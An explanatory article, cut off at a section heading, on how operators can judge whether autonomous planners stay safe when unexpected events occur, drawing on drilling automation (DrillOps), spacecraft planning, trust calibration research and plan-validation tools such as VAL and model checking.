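# How end-users can gain confidence that autonomous planners will behave safely when the unexpected happens

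## What is an autonomous planner, and what counts as an unexpected event?

An autonomous planner is software that works out which actions a machine should take, and in what order or at what times, to get from its current situation to a goal. It works at a higher level than the controllers that steer wheels and open valves, and it plans further ahead than they do, sometimes by weeks. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to around 1966, when researchers tried to give a wheeled robot some independence. By 1999 NASA was flying a planner on the Deep Space One spacecraft, and researchers have since used planners to direct underwater vehicles that inspect pipes and welds.

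Whether a system is autonomous depends as much on its surroundings as on its software. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) classes a robot in an assembly plant as automated, even though it may run all day without help, because its owners control everything it meets and can predict every decision it makes. An autonomous system makes its own decisions in surroundings that nobody has arranged for it.

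Sooner or later, something happens that the plan did not allow for. The people responsible for the machine need to know whether the planner will stay safe when that happens. They also need to know whether their confidence in the planner matches how safe it is, since users can trust a dangerous planner for years or be nervous about a safe one.

### From model to motion

A planner works from a *domain model*, a formal description of the available actions that specifies when each can be taken, what it changes, what resources it uses and how long it takes. Cashmore and Magazzeni (2017), in *AAAI-17 Tutorial on Planning and Robotics*, give the example of a rover that drives between waypoints. The action's preconditions are that the rover is at the first waypoint, the second is visible from there, and at least 8 units of energy remain. Its effects are that the rover is at the second waypoint and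 has 8 fewer units of energy.

In the simplest mathematical model of planning, a state *s* is a set of facts that hold. An action *a* is available when its preconditions are among those facts, pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), the old state with some facts added and others removed. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action is available when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal. Finding a plan requires a search that quickly gets large. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the single action "load" has 45 million versions.

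Classical planning, the textbook form, assumes that the planner starts with complete information, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing in the world changes except through the planner's own actions. Under these assumptions, nothing unexpected can happen. Later modelling languages relax these assumptions. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) sets out PDDL+, which lets a modeller describe changes that start by themselves, such as daybreak or a battery draining while demand exceeds supply. The finished plan still lists only the machine's actions and their times, so a reader cannot see from it what else has to happen for the plan to work.

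An *executive* carries out the plan. In its simplest form, it sends the next action to the controllers, waits for it to finish and then sends the one after. *Survey of Command Execution Systems for NASA Spacecraft and Robots* (Verma, Jónsson and colleagues, 2005) notes that the output of almost any planner needs additions before it can run on a real machine, such as checks for violated assumptions and loops that retry an action. The planner and executive may also use inconsistent models of the world. One of the two glitches in Remote Agent, the software on Deep Space One, came from subtle, undocumented differences between the models that its planning, execution and diagnosis layers used.

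### An inspection robot

Suppose a robot inspects valves in a process plant. It has 65 units of charge and must return to its dock with at least 10. Driving uses 2 units a minute, and each leg between the dock and valve A takes 10 to 14 minutes. Inspecting A takes 5 minutes and uses 1 unit a minute. The plan is to drive to A, inspect it and drive back. If both legs take 10 minutes, the trip uses 45 units and leaves 20.

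Fox and Long describe a similar reserve on a real spacecraft, the Mars lander Beagle 2. Its battery charge had to stay above a minimum so that a heater could run through the night and the lander could reach its next communications session.

Twenty units look like a comfortable margin over ten, but the margin is thin, as a few combinations show:

| Outward leg | Return leg | Inspections | Charge left |
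|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 10 min | 1 | 20 |
| 14 min | 10 min | 1 | 12 |
| 14 min | 14 min | 1 | 4 |
| 14 min | 14 min | 0 | 9 |
| 10 min | 14 min | 2 | 7 |

A fixed script would contain the same three commands as the plan, but it would have no way to reorder them or drop one. According to Verma and colleagues, most spacecraft in 2005 ran on simple command sequences that allowed the longest possible time for every activity. When something failed, the onboard response was general and often abandoned a whole sequence, even when parts of it could safely have continued. An engineer who scripted the robot that way would budget 61 units, see that only 4 remain, and cancel the inspection permanently.

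Planning software can do better by *replanning*, which means making a new plan during operation once the old one no longer fits, or by preparing a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state it covers. When the robot has reached valve A but not yet inspected it, a cautious policy is to inspect if at least 43 units remain and otherwise drive home. The 43 units are 5 for the inspection, 28 for the slowest drive back and 10 for the reserve. Under this policy, the robot inspects only if the drive out took 11 minutes or less.

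Even so, two 14-minute legs breach the reserve by one unit without any inspection, so no policy that lets the robot leave its dock can guarantee that it keeps its reserve. A policy may also be incomplete. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) defines a policy as a partial function from states to sets of actions, so it may have no entry for some states.

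 A run that reaches such a state simply ends there, under that paper's definition.

### Three kinds of unexpected event

If the outward leg takes 14 minutes, that is *variation within the model's bounds*. Nobody could predict that the leg would be slow, but the model allows for it, so anyone can work out the consequences in advance, as in the table. Cashmore and Magazzeni warn, however, that estimated durations are rarely accurate, and that a timed plan can become unsafe if it is dispatched as a plain sequence of actions. For long underwater missions, their group planned with the 95th percentile of each duration, which means about one action in twenty still overruns if the assumed distribution is right.

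Or suppose the robot reaches A in 10 minutes and the camera returns no usable image. If the domain model lists failure as a possible outcome of inspecting, this is a *modelled fault*, and the planner can prepare for it. The robot now has 40 units. A second attempt would leave 35, and a slow drive home would then leave 7, so the cautious choice is to return without the image. Modellers can also attach probabilities to such faults. *Risk-Aware HTN Planning Domain Models for Autonomous Vehicles and Satellites*, by Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, describes a satellite model in which switching on a second instrument takes 15 units of time with a probability of 99%, and 100 units with a probability of 1%, because the power may fail.

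Now suppose contractors have put scaffolding across the passage. In the model, this leg takes 10 to 14 minutes and the passage can't be blocked. The robot's navigation software finds a way round that takes 20 minutes, so the robot arrives at A with 25 units and needs 40 to go back the same way. Or suppose the trip goes to plan and the robot returns with 20 units, but another robot is on its dock. The model assumes that a robot that gets back can charge. The robot can drive for ten more minutes, but it has no action that would help. The blocked passage and the occupied dock are both *unmodelled events*.

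The inspection robot can at least detect the scaffolding when it blocks the way. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans written by language models, separates immediate failures, which violate a precondition and block the current action, from latent failures, which violate no precondition and produce no feedback when they occur. Replanning can deal with immediate failures because the executive receives a signal. But when the other robot takes the dock, the inspection robot may be ten minutes away at the valve, with no sign of a problem because every action so far has succeeded.

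Whether an event is unmodelled depends on the model. After the first occupied dock, an engineer can add "dock taken" as a possible state, which makes any later occupied dock a modelled fault. Cashmore and Magazzeni, who build these models for working robots, do not expect such additions to eliminate unmodelled events: "The domain model is always incomplete as well as inaccurate."

This is what makes unmodelled events the hardest to give assurance about. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the problem as an implication:

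Ĝ(*m*, *x*) ∧ *A*(*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*) ⇒ *G*(*w*, *e*)

Here Ĝ is a guarantee that engineers have proved about a model *m* and its design data *x*. *G* is the corresponding guarantee about the real machine *w* in its environment *e*, and *A* is the set of assumptions that connect the two. For the robot, Ĝ might be that it never starts an inspection unless it can still get home with 10 units. *A* includes the assumption that no leg takes longer than 14 minutes. Once the scaffolding goes up, that assumption no longer holds, so the proof is still correct about the model but doesn't apply to the robot. The robot may still get home with 10 units, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it.

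Li and colleagues extracted 423 of these assumptions from 104 research papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and concluded that authors rarely state them in a precise and testable form. Assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified. The survey covered academic papers, so industrial documents could be better or worse.

After detecting that an assumption has failed, a system still has to choose a response. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect the change, but it cannot choose between braking earlier, stopping altogether and driving only in easier conditions. The robot's executive faces the same problem in the fifteenth minute of a leg. A timer shows that something is wrong but not why, and continuing might be right if a tyre is soft but disastrous if the passage is blocked.

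An unforeseen cause is easier to handle when its effect is foreseeable. Scaffolding, a soft tyre and a closed fire door all drain the battery, so a rule about remaining charge can cover all of them without listing them. The rule doesn't cover the occupied dock, because the charge is exactly what the plan predicted.

### Trust, and whether it fits

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. *Reliance* is the act of using the agent. People don't always rely on automation they trust; an operator may, for instance, have no time to switch it on. *Trustworthiness* is how competent and reliable the system actually is under the conditions it meets. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches trustworthiness, so that people trust the system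 less where it is less reliable.

A user's confidence can be too low or too high. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* made *disuse* the standard term for rejecting automation that would have done the job. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertently violating critical assumptions, which ties it closely to unmodelled events. A supervisor who sends the robot out during a maintenance shutdown, while scaffolding is going up, is misusing it by relying on a guarantee whose assumptions no longer hold. Sending a technician to valve A every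 night is disuse if nothing in the plant has moved for a year and the robot has ample charge, because the robot could do the job safely.

Treating trust as a single level is a problem because these supervisors may hold the same opinion of the robot all year, whatever the conditions. Lee and See add *specificity*, meaning that good trust distinguishes between a system's functions and shifts as conditions change. Two hundred clean runs in a quiet plant are decent evidence only of how the robot behaves when the plant is quiet. Much research still measures trust with one overall self-rating, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out. A higher rating after a training course does not show that trust has become more accurate.

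Trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter standard from the automation literature, that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a supervisor trusts a sound robot because the salesman was charming, that trust is unwarranted, and the supervisor would have trusted a bad robot just as much. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that if none of the people involved understand a system, they will either accept it blindly or reject it entirely, even if it is perfectly safe. That seems too strong, since people can learn from a track record without understanding the mechanism. But the argument is stronger for unmodelled events, because a track record contains few of them.

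The *end-user* is the person who operates, supervises or answers for the machine, not the planner's developer. What they need to judge correctly depends on the decision they face. A driller chooses whether to let software run an operation or to take its output as advice, and then has to judge when to step in. SLB's *DrillOps advisory and DrillOps automation* offers both options. A rover operator makes most decisions in advance, by setting the no-go zones, slip limits and time limits listed in *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024). The plant supervisor decides at the start of a shift whether to release the robot at all, and later whether a robot six minutes overdue was delayed by a slow floor or by something that nobody put in the model.

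## Why does industrial use depend on end-users' confidence?

Oil and gas drilling is a useful example because a planner written by academics became a commercial product there, and the people who work beside it can turn it off. A driller deepens a well one *stand* (two or three lengths of pipe, about 30 metres in total) at a time. For each stand, the crew connects the pipe, starts the pumps and the rotation, and lowers the bit to the bottom. The driller then chooses how hard to push the bit and how fast to turn it, and works the pipe up and down to clear the hole before the next connection.

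### From scripts to a planner

People on rigs used to either plan this work by hand, which was slow and prone to error, or run a script, according to *Application of autonomous intelligent (AI) planning in drilling services industry automation*, which the University of Strathclyde submitted to Britain's national assessment of research. Engineers usually wrote a script for one location, so a crew drilling elsewhere couldn't simply reuse it.

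Drillers working by hand also differ from one another. Hildebrand's *Digital drilling system aims to close gap between well plan, rig workflow*, written for the oilfield company Schlumberger (now SLB), describes two rigs in the Middle East where four drillers had four different routines for restarting after a connection. Crews do not always follow the procedure they have, either. *Recipe for Digital Change* (Goodkey, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021), also from Schlumberger, reviewed more than a hundred failures of underground tools on one project. In most of the recorded drilling problems, the crew had applied the prescribed remedy late or not at all.

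On the rigs that Goodkey and colleagues describe, the driller gives the planner a goal, such as a finished stand, instead of running a script. The planner works out from the sensors what the rig is doing, plans the remaining steps and carries them out. It can also add steps while drilling continues, such as sending a command to the steering tool when the directional driller, who steers the well, asks for it.

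*Stick-slip* is a common problem in which the lower end of the pipe alternately stalls and spins free, which wears out the tools. In one case from the same project, the system detected the erratic torque immediately. After two minutes it began to reduce the weight on the bit and raise the rotation speed, step by step, until the torque settled. It then resumed drilling, with a margin below the settings that had triggered the problem. If the steps had failed, it would have replanned, lifted the bit, stopped the rotation and released the energy stored in the twisted pipe. A fixed script could not have done this, but stick-slip was still a modelled fault that engineers had listed in advance, and the client had chosen the remedy.

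The planner descends from POPF, which Amanda Coles, Andrew Coles, Maria Fox and Derek Long developed at Strathclyde. According to the university, POPF was the first planner that could properly handle actions that overlap in time and quantities that change continuously during an action. Schlumberger came across Fox and Long's work through a British research programme in 2011 and hired them as consultants in 2013. It tried out POPF from 2013 to 2015, when it built a demonstration system for land rigs in the United States, and ran field tests in 2016 and 2017. Meanwhile, Fox and Long, who became employees in 2016, directed work on a new commercial planner that used POPF's methods. That planner is now part of DrillOps, which entered commercial use in 2019 and also uses VAL, a program that checks plans.

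Fox and Long moved to King's College London in 2011, where they worked on connecting plans to real machines. King's College London's *AI planning research enables Schlumberger to achieve long-term goal of drilling automation* reports that, as a result of this work, the software either replans or shuts down when it detects an error during execution, depending on the situation.

### What the performance figures measure

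By 2020, DrillOps was running on 27 rigs according to Strathclyde and 28 according to King's. Both universities got the number from Schlumberger and were arguing for the impact of their own research. Strathclyde estimated the saving per well at $300,000, and King's estimated it at $500,000 or more.

Strathclyde also reports that drilling in Saudi Arabia was 17 to 30% faster. King's quotes more of the company's statement, which gives 17% as the average increase over earlier wells in the *rate of penetration*, the speed at which the bit deepens the well. The 30% comes from one section of one horizontal well, so the two figures aren't a range across similar wells.

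Goodkey and colleagues report Schlumberger's most careful comparison. The company put the system on two rigs drilling the same kind of well in the same fields as manually controlled rigs. It waited until about a year and a half into the project, when crews had finished most of their ordinary learning. Relative to the field, the rate of penetration rose by 16.4% in a year. But there were only two rigs, and they also had on-site coaches and daily attention from the project team, which may account for some of the gain.

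More recent figures are higher. *SLB Celebrates a 99% Autonomously Drilled Well Section for Equinor*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, reports SLB's statement that it drilled 99% of a 2.6-kilometre section off Brazil autonomously. In a 12-well campaign in 2024, SLB challenged its human operators to beat the software. According to SLB's paper, as summarised in JPT's *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction*, the software was 25% faster than drillers who were following its advice and 48% faster than the average for manual drilling.

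All these figures come from the company or its research partners, and nearly all of them measure speed. Whether faster drilling is also safer depends on how the speed is gained. In an article by King's College London, Long says that automated drilling is steadier and more conservative, while human drillers push the tool too hard and lose time later. Goodkey and colleagues report the opposite from two wells 300 feet apart. The human driller kept the weight on the bit far below the permitted maximum, while the software raised the settings and drilled nearly 60% faster. Both accounts could be true of different crews. But in the second, the software gained speed by working closer to a limit, which is safe only if the limit is correct.

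The closest thing to safety data is Hildebrand's report that downtime from tool failures fell by 90% after the company introduced DrillOps. This matters for safety because crews must haul the whole string of pipe out of the well when a tool fails, and Goodkey and colleagues count those extra trips and repairs among the causes of injuries. But blowouts are so rare that 27 rigs could easily run for years without one, even if the software would handle a blowout badly.

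The 99% figure has a similar weakness. In *Where automation ends and truly autonomous drilling begins*, written for SLB, Akkaoui (2026) says the hardest moments in drilling come when conditions change unexpectedly, data deteriorate or objectives conflict. He says these moments are a small part of the work but have a disproportionate effect on safety, and that even very capable systems often struggle outside the scenarios their designers anticipated. If people took over for the remaining 1% of the Brazilian section, which is 26 metres, because something unexpected had happened, the 99% figure is evidence about the easier part of the job.

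### What the driller keeps

In closed-loop mode, DrillOps operates the equipment itself, within limits that people have set, rather than only advising the driller. According to SLB's *Breaking the silo* (2025), a screen shows the driller what the system is doing and why, and the driller can take back manual control at once by touching the controls. The planner keeps planning in the background, so it can resume later from wherever the driller left off.

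People at the company describe this arrangement in different ways. At the industry panel of ICAPS (2022), the main academic conference on planning, Long said that the planner had drilled more than half a million feet "under fully autonomous control". His colleague Jan Dolejsi said there that the planner automates jobs under a human operator's supervision. Both descriptions can be right, since a driller may supervise for hours without intervening.

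Schlumberger did not expect drillers to accept the system immediately. Goodkey and colleagues describe a deployment in stages, designed partly "to encourage a higher level of trust". Drillers began on a simulator. The system then ran in shadow mode, giving advice without control, before it took over a single machine and finally the whole workflow. A coach stayed on the rig for months, but drillers kept asking the coach about faults they had already dealt with, so the company had to introduce competency tests. Goodkey and colleagues report that by the end, drillers could work without help and preferred the system to manual operation.

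The company judged its progress by *utilisation*, how much drillers used the system, and looked for the cause whenever the daily figure was low. In Lee and See's terms, utilisation measures reliance rather than trust. Investigating low figures might reveal that a driller had a good reason to switch the system off, but it is unlikely to reveal that a driller left it on when it should have been off, because that raises the figure.

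Being able to take back control helps only if the driller can tell when to do it. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway), commissioned the research institute SINTEF to study this. In its summary, the regulator warns that drillers who move from operating to supervising can lose track of what is happening. It says they need clear information about the system's state, and support during handovers of control.

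*Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023) describes an incident on the rig Mærsk Gallant in which a sensor failed and an automatically controlled valve opened too far. The pressure in the well kept dropping until the crew understood the situation. A pressure controller operated the valve, not a planner, but a planner that reads the state of the rig from sensors is exposed to the same kind of failure.

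### How often drillers switch it off

There seems to be no public count of how often drillers overrule a planner or turn it off. JPT reports SLB's claim that its autonomous steering needed far fewer interventions than human-driven drilling, but SLB sells the system, and the claim covers only one campaign.

Ottermo and colleagues at SINTEF interviewed 37 people from oil companies, drilling contractors and vendors, and found out why independent figures are missing. Companies record some overrides, for example when a crew disables an anti-collision system after a sensor fails. But crews also override or avoid functions that tend to cause stoppages and error messages, and they rarely or never report it. Companies often regard this as improper use, so crews have little reason to mention it.

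The raw data may well exist, since some vendors' recorders log every command and alarm. These recorders also have a button that the driller can press to send an email when something seems wrong, but no formal rule requires anyone to follow up. Ottermo and colleagues also cite a warning from earlier SINTEF work that users may never arrive at the right level of trust if people don't report automation errors. A driller can't learn from faults that another crew worked around and never wrote down.

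For *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023) interviewed 27 professionals connected with two Norwegian drilling automation projects. The interviews confirmed that some crews turn off systems that are fully adequate for the job, often because they do not understand what the software is calculating. On an earlier project, a crew refused to use a pipe-handling robot, and the company sent it back to shore. The interviewees also described systems that turned themselves off when they reached their operating limits, leaving the operator to choose the next step with a poor understanding of the situation.

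North American managers say much the same. In JPT's *Drilling Change Requires Changing Drillers*, Kevin Krausert, the head of a Canadian drilling company, says that when new technology runs into trouble, the crew's "first inclination is to turn it off". In JPT's *Man vs. Drilling Machine Can Be a Productive Thing*, an engineer at the oil company Hess says that automation has to make drillers' lives easier "or they will turn it off". Long describes the opposite reaction in the King's article, from the first trial of the new planner in 2016. After it had run overnight, the driller asked to keep it until the end of the shift. These are anecdotes about several products, so they show that drillers' opinions affect use, but not how often they do or whether the drillers were right.

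### Too little trust and too much

In October 2021 the regulator Petroleum Safety Authority Norway audited the Transocean Enabler, a rig that the contractor Transocean was running for the oil company Equinor. The rig used automated drilling functions other than DrillOps. The regulator's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) opens with observations from across the industry. Companies adopt automation quickly but do not always change their work processes to match. The regulator suggests that this mismatch may lower employees' trust, but does not present this as a measured result. Users also do not always understand the assumptions behind a system's actions, which can make it hard for them to take over when the system fails.

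On the rig itself, the auditors found six breaches of the regulations, and few of them seem to result from too little trust. Equinor's contract required the contractor to use the automation, and performance indicators tracked how efficiently it did so. The auditors saw 28 that timed individual operations in minutes and seconds. Some interviewees said the threshold for switching to manual control was high, and the crew were largely unaware of the risks of switching between modes. People who joined after the installation had received little practical training. Heavy use of the system under these conditions does not show that the crew trusted it.

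The software had also changed about 300 times since its installation. Transocean had mostly assessed the risk within each change, and it was unclear how the company had dealt with the effect on the whole operation. These changes make the drillers' experience a weaker basis for confidence, because what they learned about the system last year may no longer be true.

Too much trust can contribute to an accident. *A Study of a Technological Development Process*, by Sætren, Hogenboom and Laumann, describes an earlier study in which Sætren and Laumann followed the introduction of automated drilling equipment on an offshore platform. The crew accepted the technology, which change management usually counts as a success, but they trusted it so much that they stopped asking questions. The researchers concluded that this was at least part of the cause of a serious incident. Sætren's doctoral thesis,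 *Safety during changes* (2016), which draws on 43 interviews and on observation onshore and offshore, reaches the same conclusion.

The crew trusted the equipment largely because they trusted their managers in general and believed that the developers understood their work. Sætren and colleagues interviewed seven people from the development side and found that the developers had not sufficiently understood who they were building for, and that users knew too little about safe use and the possible risks. The crew were like the supervisor in the earlier example who trusts a robot because of a charming salesman, except that their trust was also wrong. This is a single case, and because the researchers kept the details of the technology confidential, outsiders can't check how much of the incident the crew's attitude explains. Still, it is evidence against treating users' acceptance as proof that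 a deployment has succeeded.

### Is confidence the bottleneck?

Many people in the industry would name other obstacles before a lack of confidence. A paper by Halliburton and Equinor, summarised in JPT, identifies the business model, not the technology, as the main problem. Oil companies often pay drilling contractors by the day, so a contractor that installs expensive software to finish a well sooner may earn less. Hildebrand adds that rigs have no standard control interface, so a contractor can install only the automation that its control-system vendor supports, and must modify every rig to run it.

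The history of DrillOps fits this explanation. Goodkey and colleagues ran their pilot on a lump-sum project, and the Saudi results that King's cites also came from lump-sum work. The price is fixed under such a contract, so Schlumberger itself gained when a well took less time. The drillers on those rigs may have been no more trusting than drillers elsewhere.

Planning specialists tend to blame difficulties with industrial use on the work around the planner. At the ICAPS panel, Hoong Chuin Lau of Singapore Management University described a "first mile" problem of getting data and knowledge from industry, and a "last mile" problem of finding a path to deployment. Long replied that both remain difficult even inside a large company that already has successes. Christian Muise, who had built dialogue systems with planners, said that the biggest hurdle by far was training people to write domain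 models. Long also pointed out that academics have little reason to spend time making software robust or able to fail gracefully.

Some of these obstacles, such as poor data or a fragile solver, are good reasons to distrust a planner, and the remedy for them is better engineering. Christina Burt, who worked on software for mines that earn four to five billion dollars a quarter, told the panel that no individual wants to be responsible when an algorithm fails on an edge case and production stops. For that reason, she was reluctant to use open-source solvers. She was concerned about lost production and blame, not injury, but she still lacked confidence in how the software would handle unexpected events, and a solver that was faster on average would not change that.

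Nobody seems to have compared companies that adopted planners with companies that did not, so we cannot rank these causes from the evidence. It suggests that whether a planner reaches a rig depends largely on contracts, interfaces and modelling skill. Confidence matters more once the planner is there, because it affects whether drillers leave the system running, how much control they hand over and how ready they are to take it back. However, a contract can also require drillers to use a system they don't trust.

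Drillers and mine managers also can't easily judge a planner by inspecting it. Mark Boddy of Adventium Labs told the panel that the people who own a planning problem don't know enough to design or maintain the model. They depend on the developers to tell them what assumptions it contains.

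## How can a planner's model and plans be checked before anything runs?

Drillers and mine managers can ask for a separate program to check every plan before the machine moves, even if they can't judge the planner by reading its domain model. This check, called *plan validation*, computes step by step whether the plan is executable and reaches its goal according to the domain model. Validation is much easier than planning because the validator follows a given plan instead of searching for one. It works the same way whether the plan came from a planner, a person or a language model.

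### Following one plan through the model

The usual validator for timed plans is VAL, which DrillOps also uses. Howey, Long and Fox first developed it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004).

VAL divides the plan at every moment when an action starts or ends. At each moment, it first checks the conditions that had to hold throughout the interval since the previous one, such as a minimum battery charge, and then updates the quantities that changed continuously during that interval. Next, it checks the preconditions of whatever starts or ends at that moment and applies the effects. At the end of the plan, it checks whether the goal has been met. A plan is valid if it passes all of these checks.

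The inspection robot's goal is to inspect valve A and return to the dock, and its charge must never fall below 10. The table shows the same plan with 10-minute legs and with 14-minute legs.

| Moment | Minute (fast legs) | Charge | Minute (slow legs) | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dock | 0 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Reaches A, starts inspecting | 10 | 45 | 14 | 37 |
| Finishes, starts back | 15 | 40 | 19 | 32 |
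| Reaches the dock | 25 | 20 | 33 | 4 |

The plan is valid if the legs are fast but fails if they are slow, because the charge then drops below the reserve after minute 30, when the robot still has three minutes to drive.

The robot's charge falls in a straight line between rows, so a validator needs to check only the two ends of each interval. Curves are harder to check because they can meet a condition at both ends and break it in between. Howey and colleagues give the condition *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at *t* = 1. VAL therefore has to calculate where the curve crosses zero, which it can do only for some kinds of function. On the Beagle 2 lander, the battery's charge depended on solar power and on several overlapping activities. VAL could detect a plan in which the charge dipped too low early on and then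 recovered.

Some changes happen without any action. *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) gives the example of a tank that must be nearly empty but must not run dry. The plan opens a valve, increases the flow and later reduces it, but too late, so the tank runs dry even though no action in the plan specifies this. To find such events, VAL searches the interval between each pair of actions for events whose conditions become true. It takes the earliest, updates all quantities to that time and applies the event. It then searches the rest of the interval again, because the event may have changed what happens next. VAL checks the goal only after the last event that follows the last action, so a plan can't pass by ending just before an event that would make the goal false.

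VAL calculates the times of these events with limited accuracy. If two events fall very close together, it may put them in the wrong order, and a quantity that just reaches a threshold may or may not trigger an event. Users should be wary of a plan that passes with no margin.

When a plan fails, VAL can report which condition was false and what would have to change. For example, a factory plan might fail because nobody switched a machine on first. Howey and colleagues used this in their work on Beagle 2, where a person wrote the plan, VAL listed the faults and the person tried again. They recommended starting this way to build trust where people resist handing a job over to an autonomous system. That seems sensible, since operators can watch VAL catch mistakes they recognise, but the paper gives no measurements of trust.

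### Can users trust the validator?

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that VAL's code contains many optimisations for speed, which sometimes make it hard to see how the code relates to the definition of the planning language, so the two may not match. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) addresses this with a new validator and a proof that it implements a precise definition of a valid timed plan. Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, checked the proof. On problems from the 2014 planning competition, the new validator always gave the same result as VAL and never took more than a second.

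This agreement is good evidence that VAL is right about ordinary timed plans. But the proof doesn't cover the part of the program that reads the input files. The validator's list of supported features also leaves out numeric quantities, so it couldn't check the robot's battery. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well VAL handles continuous change and outside events, where its arithmetic is most likely to go wrong.

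*PPS* (Scala, Percassi and Vallati, 2026) reports that support for validating models with those features is still very limited, and offers a simulator that advances in fixed time steps. The simulator can print the complete state at every step, which helps a modeller see whether, for example, a simulated battery drains the way a real one does. The user chooses the step size, and if it is too large, the output will not show a dip in charge that starts and ends between two steps.

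### When nobody can choose the durations

Both halves of the robot's table come from the same plan and differ only in the durations, which nobody knows before the robot leaves. PDDL, the most common family of planning languages, is little help with such unknown durations. Hoffmann, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) point out in *Let's Learn their Language?* that it lets a modeller give a range for a duration but assumes that the planner controls the actual value.

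For the battery there is an easy way round this. A slower drive always uses more charge, so an engineer can check the slowest case and ignore the rest. Rules about timing don't always have a single worst case. Suppose that the robot blocks a walkway while it waits at valve A, so it must start inspecting within 2 minutes of arriving. If the drive takes *d* minutes and the inspection starts *s* minutes after the robot leaves the dock, the rule is

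*d* ≤ *s* ≤ *d* + 2, where 10 ≤ *d* ≤ 14.

A plan with a fixed start time needs one value of *s* that works for every *d*. No such value exists here, because the slowest drive requires *s* to be at least 14 and the fastest requires it to be at most 12. This plan therefore lacks *strong controllability*, the property that someone can set all of a timed plan's controllable times in advance and still meet every constraint, whatever the other durations turn out to be within their bounds.

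It does have *dynamic controllability*, which means the executive can always complete the plan by reacting to durations as it observes them. The instruction "start on arrival" sets *s* = *d*, which always satisfies the rule.

But the executive can't react to something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the camera also needs to warm up, and the executive must switch it on between 3 and 5 minutes before the robot arrives. The right time is between minutes 5 and 7 for a 10-minute drive, and between minutes 9 and 11 for a 14-minute drive. At minute 7 the robot is still driving in both cases, so the executive can't distinguish them. Switching the camera on then may be too early, but waiting may be too late. Every duration has a suitable schedule (a property called *weak controllability*), but the plan isn't dynamically controllable.

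An engineer who learns this before deployment can change the design. For example, if the camera can stay on for up to 7 minutes before arrival, switching it on at minute 7 always works.

Dynamic controllability should give a user more confidence than a plan that is valid for typical durations, because it covers every duration within the bounds. But it covers only timing. A robot that takes 14 minutes to reach A and starts inspecting on arrival follows the walkway rule but will still drop below its battery reserve if the drive home is slow.

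### Checking every schedule at once

A *flexible plan* gives each change a time window instead of an exact time, so one plan stands for a huge number of schedules, too many to check one by one with VAL. *Model checking* explores every state that a modelled system can reach to find out whether a property always holds. If the property doesn't hold, the model checker produces a run that breaks it.

*Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) applied this to MrSPOCK, a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express spacecraft. MrSPOCK schedules scientific observations near the lowest point of the orbit, maintenance around the highest, and communication when a ground station is in view.

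Their software translates the model and the plan into input for two existing model checkers, NuSMV and UPPAAL. It represents the spacecraft's operating mode as a small state machine with a clock, and does the same for the orbit and the ground stations. The plan becomes another state machine, which can change state only at the planned times or, in a flexible plan, within the planned windows. Another, the observer, enters a failure state if the spacecraft's behavior no longer matches the plan, or if the spacecraft does something forbidden, such as communicating when no ground station is in view. The model checker then determines whether the observer can ever reach that failure state.

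A user who hears that a plan has passed verification needs to know which formula it passed. In the logic that these tools use, AG(*ok*) means that every possible run stays free of failure throughout, while EG(*ok*) means only that at least one run does. Cesta and colleagues propose EG(*ok*) as a first check on a flexible plan. This check is weak, since the robot's round trip would pass just because both legs might take 10 minutes. The researchers also propose stronger checks, such as whether a science task can always finish safely regardless of when it starts.

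Cesta and colleagues ran the checks on plans of 1 to 10 days, with 45 to 335 tasks, and UPPAAL was the faster tool. MrSPOCK's plans set every change at a fixed time, so these figures don't show how large a flexible plan the method can handle. The translation takes minutes, whereas Cesta and colleagues say that people doing it by hand typically need weeks or months and make mistakes.

The checks also found a serious, previously unknown bug in MrSPOCK's optimiser. Maintenance windows have to be between two and five orbits apart, but the optimiser could produce plans that broke this rule. The rule was in the solver's code but not in the domain model, so a check against the domain model alone would have missed the error.

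Cesta and colleagues expect users to trust a planner more when they can run an independent checker before execution. Planners weigh many constraints at once and often produce solutions that users find neither obvious nor immediately acceptable, and even engineers struggle to verify these by reading them. The optimiser bug is a good reason to keep the checker independent, since a planner that checks its own work may repeat its own mistake. However, Cesta and colleagues report only run times and a bug, not whether the people who plan Mars Express operations trusted MrSPOCK more afterwards or whether more trust would have been justified. A passing result could also make users too confident about things that nobody checked.

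### Checking the domain model

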